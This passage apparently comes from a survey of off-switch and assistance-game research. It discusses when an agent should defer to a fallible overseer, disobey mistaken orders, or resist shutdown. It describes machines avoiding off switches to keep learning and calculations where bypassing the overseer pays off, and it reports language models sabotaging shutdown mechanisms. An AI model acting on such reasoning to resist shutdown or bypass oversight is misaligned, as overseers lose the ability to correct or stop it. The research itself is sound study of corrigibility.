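switch off: 0

wait: E[π(U) × U]

The incentive to wait, Δ, is the difference between waiting and the better of the other two:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

An overseer who knows U and never makes a mistake allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting then yields U or 0, whichever is larger. In every case this is at least as good as either acting or switching off, so it is at least as good on average, and Δ can't be negative. Δ is positive whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The overseer's verdict is free information about whether U is above or below zero, and the same reasoning shows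 why free information never hurts a rational decision-maker.

The argument works only because the person's decision depends on U. Suppose instead that a loose cable cuts the agent's power half the time, whatever the agent is about to do. Waiting to see whether the power fails has an expected value of E[U]/2, which is never higher than the better of acting, worth E[U], and switching off, worth 0. The agent therefore has a reason to accept an interruption only if it carries information about U.

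### How many mistakes are too many

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting yields 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the overseer gives the wrong verdict with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 as long as e is below 1/3. If the agent is surer that the action is good, with a probability of 0.95, acting yields 8.5 and waiting yields 9.5 − 10.5e. Waiting is then better only if the overseer is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

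| | 80% chance of a good action | 95% chance of a good action |
|---|---|---|
| Acting | 4 | 8.5 |
| Waiting, e = 0 | 8 | 9.5 |
| Waiting, e = 0.1 | 6.8 | 8.45 |
| Waiting, e = 0.2 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| Waiting, e = 0.4 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

In general, let G be the probability of a good action times its average gain, and L the probability of a bad action times its average loss. Waiting is the best option while

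e < min(G, L) / (G + L)

In the first case G is 8 and L is 4, which gives 4/12. The threshold never exceeds one half, and reaches it only when G and L are equal and the agent cannot tell whether to act.

The agent has to rely on its own estimate of e. If e is 0.2 but the agent believes it is 0.4, the agent expects only 3.2 from waiting, so it acts and gets 4, when waiting would have given 5.6.

Real overseers are rarely as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow the two rates to differ and describe the decision with five numbers: the probability p that the action is good, the average gain g from good actions, the average loss l from bad ones, the share a of good actions that the overseer allows, and the share s of bad actions that the overseer stops. Then

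value of waiting = p × a × g − (1 − p) × (1 − s) × l

Subtracting the value of acting, p × g − (1 − p) × l, shows that waiting beats acting when

(1 − p) × s × l > p × (1 − a) × g

The left side is the harm that the overseer prevents, and the right side is the benefit that the overseer blocks. (The paper's main theorem prints s where 1 − s belongs, and the corollary that compares acting with waiting has a similar slip. The proof of the theorem has the right version.)

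By this test, even a very inattentive overseer can be worth asking. The Claude Code testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. With the payoffs above, such a reviewer prevents an average loss of 0.136 × 4 = 0.54 per action. Claude Code's users reject 3% of single commands. Even if all of those were harmless, the reviewer would block an average benefit of 0.03 × 8 = 0.24, so waiting would still be better. But late in a session, only about 5% of the testers stopped the command. At that rate, the reviewer prevents a loss of only 0.05 × 4 = 0.20, which is less than 0.24, so acting is better. An agent that followed this calculation would ask early in the session and then stop, even though its own questions may have caused the inattention.

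### Errors that depend on the stakes

The five numbers that Wängberg and colleagues use are sufficient only if the chance of an error doesn't depend on how good or bad the action is, although they present them as sufficient for any pattern of errors. Suppose half of the bad actions lose 1 and the other half lose 39, so the average loss is still 20. The overseer allows 90% of good actions and stops 50% of bad ones. The formula gives 7.2 − 2 = 5.2 for waiting, which is better than acting. If the overseer stops all of the large losses and none of the small ones, waiting is worth 7.1. If the overseer stops only the small ones, waiting is worth 3.3, and the agent should act. The formula gives the right answer in both cases if s is the share of the total loss that the overseer prevents, rather than the share of bad actions it stops.

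Waiting for the overseer's decision can be better than acting at a slightly higher error rate if the overseer makes softmax choices than if the error rate is constant, because large mistakes are rarer. In the original example, with its values of +10 and −20, waiting beats acting when the softmax overseer's precision λ is above about 0.053. At that precision the overseer blocks 37% of good actions and allows 26% of bad ones, and is wrong about 35% of the time overall. With a constant error rate, waiting beats acting only if the overseer is wrong less than one third of the time.

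### When the value can be any number

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the agent's belief about U is a normal distribution, a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For such a belief, integration by parts gives

E[π(U) × U] = μ × E[π] + σ² × E[π′]

where π′ is the slope of π, or how quickly the overseer becomes more willing to allow an action as its value rises. If μ is positive, the best alternative to waiting is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves −μ × (1 − E[π]) + σ² × E[π′], and 1 − E[π] is the probability that the overseer stops the agent. If μ is negative, the best alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and E[π] is the probability that the overseer allows the action. In both cases the probability is that of a correction, meaning that the overseer overrules the agent's best guess. The two cases therefore combine into one formula:

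Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

The last term is what the agent would lose if corrections came at random, like the power cuts, and the first term is what it gains because they don't come at random. The gain is large when the agent has a lot to learn (σ² is high) and the verdict depends strongly on the value of the action (E[π′] is high). For a softmax overseer, π′ equals λ × π × (1 − π), which is zero when λ is zero and close to zero when the overseer almost always gives the same verdict, in which case the agent learns little from hearing it.

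If the belief is normal, with the same mean (4) and standard deviation (12) as the two-outcome example, and the overseer never errs, the first term is 4.53. The overseer corrects the machine 37% of the time, so the second term is 1.48 and Δ is 3.05. If the overseer errs 20% of the time at every value, the first term falls to 2.72, corrections become slightly more common, and Δ falls to 1.03. Waiting remains the best option up to an error rate of about 30%. With a standard deviation of 3, that limit falls to 3%.

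With σ = 0 the first term disappears, so an agent that is certain of U never gains by waiting and loses whenever the overseer might overrule it wrongly. (The paper's separate formula for this case has its two lines swapped.) Sometimes the agent is right not to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It is clear what the car should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

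Making an agent less certain strengthens its incentive to wait, but too much uncertainty makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that gets a noisy reading of what a customer wants. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty in the reading. When it was more uncertain than that, it was more willing to wait but less useful, because an agent that ignores good evidence about its options can't tell which one to propose. The loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

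### Uncertainty learned from choices

In practice an agent has to get its uncertainty from data. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) models this step. A person sends a robot a message consisting of choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The choices contain errors, which become more likely as the options get closer in value. The robot uses the message to estimate how much the person likes each recipe, then decides whether to make a new recipe, keep the old one or let the person choose.

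The results match those of the original game. If the person makes no errors, letting them choose is never worse than the alternatives. If they do make errors, a robot without uncertainty never lets them choose. Suppose the robot is sure that the new recipe is better by 4 and expects the person to pick it 80% of the time. Letting them choose is then worth 3.2, compared with 4 for making the new recipe without asking. If the person makes errors and the robot is uncertain, whether it should let them choose depends on the size of the errors and of the uncertainty.

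Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 choices. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the person's tastes never deferred. Three robots that also tracked their uncertainty did defer, and they made similar decisions even though their approximations differed in quality. Even a rough measure of uncertainty may therefore be much better than none.

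Asking also takes the person's time, which can be counted as a deduction from the value of the outcome. If every question carries a deduction, a robot that is certain never asks, even when the person makes no errors. In the example with values of +10 and −20, asking a flawless overseer is worthwhile as long as the deduction is below 4. If the overseer errs 20% of the time, the deduction must be below 1.6.

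Benavoli and colleagues criticise the earlier model by Wängberg and colleagues for treating a mistaken person as someone who deliberately minimises their own utility. This doesn't affect the calculations, because with only two options any mistake picks the worse one. Their more serious objection is that the robot in that model never learns what the person prefers. Their own model still assumes that the robot has correct prior beliefs about people's tastes and how often they err.

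### An overseer who lacks information

An overseer can reason perfectly and still give a wrong verdict because the agent knows something they don't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study this case. In their first example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

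| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 expects −1 from the code and stops it, while a person with version 2.0 expects +2 and allows it. The average payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks about modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

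The person makes the best decision possible with what they know. But their verdict is always right when the code is modern and always wrong when it is legacy, since they then block a gain of 3 on one version and allow a loss of 1 on the other. An average error rate of 50% would hide this difference, so the break-even test has to use the error rate in the situation that the agent can see.

Giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a second example there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely types of code:

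| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the person sees only the first digit of the version. If the assistant always asks, the person allows the code on version 2 and stops it on version 1, where running it would lose 0.75 on average. The overall average is then 6/6 = 1, and no other arrangement does better. If the assistant instead runs code A without asking, the average falls to 5/6.

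Now suppose the person sees the full version number. If the assistant still always asks, the person stops the code on version 1.0 and allows it on the other two, for an average of 7/6. But the person can't tell the types of code apart, so on version 1.0 they give up the gain of 1 from code A to avoid the loss of 5 from code B. If the assistant runs code A without asking and asks only about code B, the average rises to 8/6. The extra information makes both parties better off, but the assistant's best policy is now to bypass the person half the time.

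Garber and colleagues prove that always asking is optimal if the overseer knows everything relevant that the agent knows, and that never asking is optimal if the agent knows everything relevant that the overseer knows. Between these cases, giving the agent less information can make it ask less often. If the agent can tell the overseer everything it has observed, it can always defer without loss, but a limited channel may not help. In one family of games, letting the agent send one additional message changes its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

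Garber and colleagues argue that an agent that bypasses the overseer in these games may do harm even though it acts for the overseer's benefit, because the payoff in the model may leave out some of what people care about. In that case, the policy with the highest payoff isn't necessarily the best one. They don't know how often this happens in practice. Their results also depend on the assumptions that asking the overseer doesn't reduce the payoff and that the game lasts one round.

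### Asking as a warning

When an agent asks only about dangerous actions, the question itself is a warning, but the overseer has to understand it as one. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that proposes to take an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf bracket is damaged, which the operator can't see from the floor. The operator knows how much an accident would matter, which the robot doesn't know.

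For an operator who cares about accidents, the move is worth +430 if the bracket is sound and −840 if it is damaged. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance of damage, so they expect the move to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49. If they treat a question from the robot as routine, they will approve the move. The robot can predict this, and asking would lower the payoff by 100, so it makes the move without asking, and the shelf collapses.

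If both parties understand that the robot asks only when it has found a problem, the operator stops the move as soon as the robot asks. The robot thinks there is a 50% chance that the operator cares about accidents, so this agreement gains an average of 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per proposed move. It is worthwhile whenever the chance that the operator cares is above 100/840, or about 12%, however rare damaged brackets are. An operator who ignores the warning will intervene only if they already think the chance of damage is above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

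Over many rounds the operator can learn from accidents. In the warehouse one accident may be enough, because a robot with a sound bracket never drops anything. Learning is slower when the outcomes are ambiguous. If an operator starts out thinking there is a 5% chance of damage, and each harmful round raises the log-odds by an average of 0.1, reaching 34% takes at least 23 such rounds on average. The operator will ignore the robot's first question, but asking it can still speed up the learning if the operator remembers it in the next round.

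Tong suggests designing the interface so that the agent asks rarely enough for its questions to be informative. An agent that asks about every command, and gets approval for 97% of them, gives almost no warning by asking.

### Learning when to ask

In the Oversight Game, Overman and Bayati let the two players learn from experience when to ask and when to oversee, instead of calculating an incentive from beliefs about the overseer. Both players receive the same reward, which heavily penalises unsafe actions and slightly penalises asking and overseeing.

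Overman and Bayati tested this on 144 simulated office and household tasks with vague instructions, such as an instruction to place a first trade that didn't say how much to buy. Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters played the agent and the human. On tasks held back from training, the agent asked in 99.4% of the risky situations and 3.9% of the safe ones, and the model playing the human chose to oversee in 99.8% and 2.7%. Both models were trained with the same reward, and oversight in a risky situation always prevented the violation. The experiment shows that the two models can learn to coordinate, but it did not test how the agent copes with a person who makes mistakes.

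Overman and Bayati also prove that, under certain conditions, the human doesn't lose when the agent gains by acting without asking. This is true by definition when both have the same reward. The theorem also covers some games with different rewards, as long as one shared function tracks what each player gains by changing policy and the human doesn't benefit merely from being asked. A looser version allows each player's reward to differ from a shared one by up to κ per step. The human may then lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the loss could reach 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe action in their grid simulation.

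Another result is that there is a safe pair of policies with the least possible oversight, and neither player can reduce the burden of oversight by changing only their own policy while staying safe. But the game also has a bad equilibrium in which the agent never asks and the human never oversees. Neither player does better by changing alone, because asking a human who isn't overseeing, or overseeing an agent that isn't asking, carries a penalty and changes nothing. In the grid simulation, the players began by asking and overseeing about half the time, so they had many chances to discover that doing both together helps. An agent whose overseer has already stopped paying attention may never discover this.

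### The agent judges its own judge

In the off-switch game, the agent decides whether the overseer is reliable enough to overrule it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists two conditions for deference. The agent must have well-calibrated uncertainty about its goal, and it must believe that the overseer's interventions are a reasonably good guide to that goal. If either condition fails, the agent may lose its incentive to defer.

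An agent can therefore go wrong by underestimating the overseer or by overestimating itself. In the original example, suppose the agent knows that the overseer errs 20% of the time but believes that 95% of its own proposals are good, when only 80% are. Its threshold is then 9.5%, which is below the overseer's error rate, so it acts without deferring and gets 4 instead of 5.6. It would lose the same amount by believing that the overseer errs 40% of the time.

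Overconfidence also distorts how an agent interprets a correction. If 80% of its proposals are good and the overseer errs 20% of the time, a proposal the overseer stops has a 50% chance of being good. An agent that believes 95% of its proposals are good puts this chance at 83%, so it regards most corrections as the overseer's mistakes. Since behaviour alone can't identify what the overseer wants, further corrections may not change that belief.

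An agent that overestimates the overseer's error rate may also never correct its estimate. If it believes e is 0.4 when it is really 0.2, it acts without asking, so it sees no verdicts to compare with results. An agent that makes the opposite mistake keeps asking and can use the verdicts to correct its estimate. Designers could keep overestimates from persisting by making the agent ask about a random sample of actions, regardless of how useful it expects the answers to be.

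Another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, is that the agent in their game can learn about U only from the overseer. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. In the example, an agent that could learn every action's true value some other way would get 8 without the overseer, compared with 5.6 for waiting at an error rate of 20%. A similar problem arises with repeated orders if the agent eventually learns enough from them to stop deferring.

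### Answers to the objection

One answer is to make the agent's estimates accurate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Benavoli and colleagues both recommend agents that represent their uncertainty about values correctly. The agent also needs a good estimate of e, the overseer's error rate, which designers can measure by giving overseers cases with known answers. They would have to repeat the measurement, since the rate can change within a session. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the game in which only the human knows the reward, goes further by having the agent learn its goal from the human. According to *The Veto Variable*, an agent built this way has a reason to protect the human's ability to correct it if its model of the human is right.

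Other proposals try to make an agent defer regardless of how likely it thinks the human is to be wrong. Wängberg and colleagues list three: adjusting the agent's utility so that it is indifferent between being switched off and continuing, preventing it from learning that anyone can switch it off, and making it prefer being switched off. Each has a weakness. An indifferent agent has no reason to resist the switch but also no reason to keep it working. An agent that can't learn about the switch must stay ignorant of an important fact, and one that prefers to be off may not do any work.

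Overman and Bayati mention a 2025 proposal by Nayebi to rank an agent's objectives in strict order, so that no gain on a lower one can make up for a loss on a higher one. If deference ranks above the task, the agent's opinion of the overseer no longer affects whether it defers. *The Veto Variable* also describes Christiano's idea that training an agent by rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance could make its willingness to accept correction stable. The agent wouldn't have to calculate whether deferring is worthwhile, but the trained habit would have to persist in situations that training didn't cover.

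Always deferring to an overseer has a drawback when the overseer is unreliable. The table compares two policies, acting and always waiting, for an agent that believes 80% of its proposals are good. In the second row, that belief is wrong and only half of the proposals are good.

| | Acting | Waiting, e = 0.2 | Waiting, e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of proposals are good | 4 | 5.6 | 3.2 |
| 50% of proposals are good | −5 | 2 | −1 |

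With an overseer who errs 40% of the time, the rule loses 0.8 per action if the agent is right about its proposals and saves 4 if the agent is wrong. The rule is therefore worth having if there is more than a one in six chance that the agent is this wrong. A well-calibrated agent would already account for that chance and would wait without a rule, so designers need the rule when they can't tell whether the agent is well calibrated.

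## Following orders while learning what the person wants

Over many decisions, an agent can use a person's earlier orders to judge whether the latest one is a mistake. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) describes a model in which a person orders an action each round, and the agent either obeys or does something else. Both want the same result, but only the person knows how much weight to give each feature of an action, such as its speed or disk use. An action's reward is the sum of its features, each multiplied by its weight. The weights stay the same while the available actions change, so an order about one set of actions also helps the agent judge others.

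### What an agent gains by disobeying

Obedience is the probability that the agent carries out the order. The autonomy advantage is the average extra reward the agent earns compared with an agent that always obeys.

Suppose a server agent can use a quick method or a careful one. The person giving it orders always wants the same method, but orders the right one 80% of the time. The right method is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. If the agent starts out believing that the person is equally likely to want either method, it does best to use whichever one the person has ordered more often. It obeys the first order, but if the first two orders are for the careful method and the third is for the quick one, it treats the third as a slip. The table also includes a person who orders the right method only 60% of the time.

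| Orders so far | Obedience (80% right) | Advantage (80% right) | Obedience (60% right) | Advantage (60% right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 5 | 81% | 0.14 | 70% | 0.08 |
| 25 | 80% | 0.20 | 62% | 0.25 |
| Unlimited | 80% | 0.20 | 60% | 0.40 |

As an agent learns what a person wants, the share of orders it follows falls towards the share that are right, because once it knows, it follows an order only when it would have chosen the same action anyway. If the person often makes mistakes, the agent can improve more on their orders, but the improvement takes longer because each order is weaker evidence of what the person wants.

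Milli and colleagues prove that an ideal learner never does worse on average than a blindly obedient agent, because the learner can always obey and it picks the action with the highest expected reward given all the orders so far. If the person sometimes errs, the learner eventually does better than the obedient agent, which it can do only by disobeying some orders. The proof assumes that the learner has a correct model of the person and gives some probability to the true reward weights.

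Simulations showed the same pattern. Each round offered 10 actions with 10 features. The researchers drew the weights and features at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The simulated person chose actions by softmax with precision λ = 0.5.

### When the assumed precision matters

The ideal learner combines the orders with its prior beliefs about the weights. A maximum-likelihood learner has no prior beliefs and uses the weights that make the recorded orders most probable. It takes the same actions whatever λ it assumes, because only the product of λ and the reward enters the softmax formula. A learner that assumes twice the true λ therefore infers weights half as large, and halving all the weights doesn't change which action is best.

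The ideal learner doesn't have this protection. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the person wants the quick method, and the first order is for the careful one. If it assumes the person is right 80% of the time, the chance falls to 69% and it disobeys. If it assumes 95%, the chance falls to 32% and it obeys. The maximum-likelihood learner obeys in both cases. It obeys any first order that would be the best action under some set of weights, provided the designer lets the weights be large enough. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest this simpler learner may be the safer choice early on, even though the ideal one does better when its model is right.

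The protection works only if the same λ applies to every order. If a reviewer is careful in the morning and careless in the afternoon, a learner that gives both sets of orders equal weight can infer the wrong priorities. This may be why Ghosal and colleagues, whose learners combined several types of feedback, found that the value of λ did matter.

### Missing and superfluous features

A learner can also have the wrong list of features. Suppose the quick method is worth 1 more than the careful one in four jobs out of five. In the fifth it endangers customer data and is worth 10 less. The person orders the better method 90% of the time. One learner's model includes the risk to customer data, and another's includes only speed. In the long run, with the careful method counted as 0, they compare as follows:

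| Agent | Obedience | Average reward per job |
|---|---|---|
| Always obeys | 100% | 0.52 |
| Learns, knows about speed and data | 90% | 0.80 |
| Learns, knows only about speed | 74% | −1.20 |

The person orders the quick method in 74% of jobs. A learner whose model includes only speed concludes that the person likes the quick method and errs 26% of the time, so it always uses the quick method. This overrides nearly all the orders that would have protected the data. More orders only increase its confidence in this conclusion, and because it overestimates the person's error rate, it also overestimates how much it gains by disobeying.

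In the simulations, too, learners with missing features obeyed less than they should have and sometimes did worse than blind obedience. Learners with superfluous features obeyed more than they should have. If a learner's model includes the day of the week, for example, it may attribute an odd order on a Tuesday to a preference about Tuesdays and obey it, while a learner without that feature would treat the order as a mistake. With enough orders, the learner finds that the day doesn't matter, and its advantage over blind obedience reaches the same limit as with the correct list of features. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should prefer too many features to too few.

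### A trial period

They also propose a way to detect missing features. The agent obeys every order during a trial period. For each of these orders, it works out what it would have done if that had been the first order it ever received, and then calculates

agreement = number of trial orders it would have obeyed / number of trial orders

A maximum-likelihood learner disobeys a first order only if no feature weights could make the ordered action the best one. The learner should therefore agree with close to 100% of first orders if its list of features is complete and few orders are inexplicable. If agreement is low, the agent keeps obeying permanently. Otherwise, it starts acting on its own estimate of what the person wants.

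Suppose the learner's model includes only one feature, price, and the learner has ten actions to choose from. Someone who cares only about price will want either the cheapest action or the most expensive, so an order for any of the other eight doesn't fit the model. In the simulations, a trial of ten orders improved the results of learners with missing features and didn't worsen the results of the others.

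However, the test can miss a serious omission. The server example has only two methods, so a preference for speed or for slowness can explain any single order. Agreement is 100%, so the agent passes the test and then endangers the data. The test also misses the omission in the simulated setting if the learner's model includes only nine of the ten features. The ten actions are then random points in nine-dimensional space, and each is a corner of the shape they form, so for each action, some set of weights makes it the best.

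*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) takes a more gradual approach with a robot arm that people guide or correct by hand. The robot estimates how well its best hypothesis explains what the person did. If a demonstration keeps the arm away from a laptop and the robot's model includes distance from the laptop, its confidence is high and it learns from the demonstration. If no hypothesis fits, its confidence is low and it treats all its hypotheses as about equally likely.

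This confidence plays the role of λ, so a low value could mean either that the person is careless or that the agent's model is missing a feature. An agent with a complete model gains most by overriding a careless person, but an agent whose model is missing a feature may do better to obey. To tell the two cases apart, the agent could ask the same question again. Careless people will often change their answers, while people who care about something the agent can't see will usually give the same ones.

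### Errors in the machine itself

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that an agent may need correcting because its own code is wrong. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a game in which only the human knows the reward. In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. The robot also has a 10% chance of being faulty because a programmer got a sign wrong, which makes it value the risky action at 2 or +54. A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

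The disaster happens 5% of the time, when the robot is faulty and the person wants the safe action. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average is

0.5 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 − 0.05 × 50 = −1.05

An off switch that the robot can ignore doesn't help, because a faulty robot expects a better result from carrying on than from shutting down. If the programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that starts on the risky one. This yields 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average.

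Hard-coding an off switch fails if the robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Making robots prefer shutdown would also stop the ones that work properly. A robot made indifferent to shutdown would still avoid the switch if it gained even slightly from doing so, for example by reusing the switch's parts.

Carey also describes an error that the trial period can't detect. Suppose the robot's software treats a good action and a bad action as the same action, and always performs the bad one. During the trial, the person keeps ordering the good action and the robot predicts every order correctly, so it passes the test and then performs the bad action forever. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every shutdown order while its records show perfect agreement.

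These examples prove that deference can fail, but not that it usually will. In the first game, the average would be positive if the chance of a sign error were below about 6%. Even so, designers want an off switch mainly for when something else has gone wrong, so it should work even if the robot's values or beliefs are wrong. Carey recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify, in a system that has some incentive to keep the module and none to remove it. But *Human Control* (2023) reported that nobody had yet devised an algorithm that gives a system an incentive to accept correction across plausible toy examples.

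### The problem of fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has a related objection that doesn't depend on a programming error. In the off-switch game, a machine defers because the person has information it lacks. Once the machine has learned everything it expects to learn, it has no reason to defer. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

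*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with a machine that believes people want either blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, somebody runs for the off switch, so the machine rules out blue and considers the other two equally likely. If it guesses between them, it expects half of the possible value. Letting people switch it off is better than guessing if they would then achieve, say, 90% of the possible value themselves. But the machine could instead avoid the switch, find out which of the two people want, and make it. It expects nearly 100% of the value from this plan, so it will resist shutdown unless finding out would lose more than 10%. It can foresee all this from the start, so it may resist while it is still uncertain.

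The machine's resistance might do little harm if people wanted one of these three things. It becomes dangerous when they want something the machine hasn't considered, because the machine then treats their protests only as evidence about which of its three hypotheses is right. The agent that considers only speed has the same problem on a smaller scale, since it treats orders to protect customer data as mistakes.

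Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who helped develop the off-switch game, disputes the argument in the same post. He points out that continuing to observe is itself an action. If observing might do harm, such as by using up scarce resources, an uncertain machine has a reason to ask first, and if observing is certain to be harmless, no one has reason to object. He adds that the machine in the example can go so wrong only because its designers gave every other human preference a probability of zero.

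Yudkowsky replies that a machine will stop deferring once it expects that further evidence won't be worth the effort, even if it is still uncertain. It will then act on the average of its remaining theories. He expects that average to be far from what people value under any learning rule anyone currently knows how to write down. A perfect rule would produce a machine that does what people want, but that machine still wouldn't let them correct it, so an undetected flaw in the rule would be permanent.

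According to the post, the main disagreement is whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell argues that small errors are tolerable, because a machine whose goal differs from the true one by 0.1% would still give people at least 99.9% of the possible value. This is plausible if the two goals assign nearly the same value to every outcome. A missing feature is a different kind of error. The agent that knows only about speed is exactly right about four jobs in five but still does worse than one that simply obeys.

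### Keeping the model broad

Russell's main remedy in *Human Compatible* is for designers to give some probability to every logically possible preference, according to *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, which compares the book with an earlier paper. Suppose the server agent can see which jobs endanger customer data, but initially thinks there is only a 1% chance that the person cares. The quick method is worth −10 in these jobs if the person cares and +1 if not, so the agent should switch to the careful method once the chance passes 9%. If the person orders the careful method in 90% of risky jobs when they care and 10% when they don't, one such order raises the chance to 8% and a second raises it to 45%. If the starting probability were zero, no number of orders would raise it.

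Even with a broad prior, the agent has to assume that people usually order what they want, so the identification problem remains. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that nearly all the difficulty lies in choosing the rule for updating the prior.

A broad model also takes more computation, and Carey considers it intractable to reason about every possible set of values. More recent work has made large models more practical. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about 10^400 possible goals, but these still come from a structured set that the designers chose, which may not include the right one.

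### Preferences that keep changing

Even a machine with a broad model could eventually run out of things to learn. Russell (2022) accepts in *If We Succeed* that a machine can replace its uncertainty with an average if nothing could ever resolve that uncertainty. But averaging is a mistake while more evidence is available, and people keep producing evidence because experience changes what they want.

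*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses a repeated assistance game in which the person's preferences can change every round. The person sees the current preference and acts, and the assistant sees only that action before choosing its own, so it can never learn everything in advance. The paper gives the first efficient learning methods with a proven guarantee for this game. Over time, the pair's average reward reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture about computation is false. Halving the bound on any shortfall below 63% takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the two parties share a codebook from the start.

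The guarantee requires the person to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after each round. It also requires that the assistant's behaviour doesn't affect the person's preferences. Russell warns that a machine might gradually change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

If a person's preferences change over time, a machine has a reason to keep listening to them, but not necessarily to defer to them. In the off-switch game, an agent that is nearly sure an action is good should defer only to an overseer who almost never errs. An agent can therefore remain uncertain forever, yet not be uncertain enough to defer to an ordinary person.

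### Deference as a constraint

Other researchers want the machine to accept correction whatever it concludes about the person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, show that a bonus for obeying a shutdown order isn't enough, because a task worth 101 outweighs a bonus of 100. Like Nayebi, they rank obeying the order strictly above doing the task. The machine prefers to shut down only when the person orders it to.

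Stating the priority in words may not be enough. Benavoli and colleagues cite an experiment in which several language models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Moving the instruction to allow shutdown into the system prompt, which is supposed to take precedence over users' requests, made most of the models more likely to resist.

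*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), which sets out Nayebi's ranking, also shows that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent. An agent that obeys an incompetent overseer accepts correction but does harm, and a skilled agent that ignores everyone may do good. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to modify any goal so that a machine pursuing it accepts updates, even if the machine isn't already pursuing human values. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) goes further and gives the agent only one goal, the person's power to correct it. If the person asks for drawings of cats, the agent draws them because ignoring an order would reduce that power.

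An agent that must obey every order loses the whole autonomy advantage, which is 0.20 per round with a person who is right 80% of the time. An agent that must obey only shutdown orders loses less, since it can still correct ordinary mistakes in other orders. The shutdown constraint helps only if somebody notices the problem and presses the switch.

An agent should also refuse some orders because it can see a danger that the person can't. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models this on a guide dog that won't lead its handler into traffic. The assistant gets +1 for blocking a harmful order and −1 for blocking a harmless one, and it doesn't need to know the person's goal. If a safe route to the goal exists, optimal play reaches the goal. But the game can also contain "safety traps", groups of situations from which the goal can't be reached. In a safety trap, the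 assistant can collect rewards indefinitely by blocking one harmful order after another. The analysis assumes that the assistant always recognises harm correctly.

Real machines will sometimes refuse wrongly, so *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Collins, 2026) argues that a machine should give reasons for refusing and that people should be able to override some refusals. The reasons could also expose a missing feature. If the server agent said it was ignoring an order for the careful method because the person usually prefers speed, the person would learn that the agent hadn't considered the customer data, and could stop the job before it did any damage.

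## Partners and opponents whose mistakes can be predicted

In a joint task or a contest, the agent often has to act before it knows what the other party will do, so it needs to predict their next move, including any mistakes.

### Partners who are not copies of the agent

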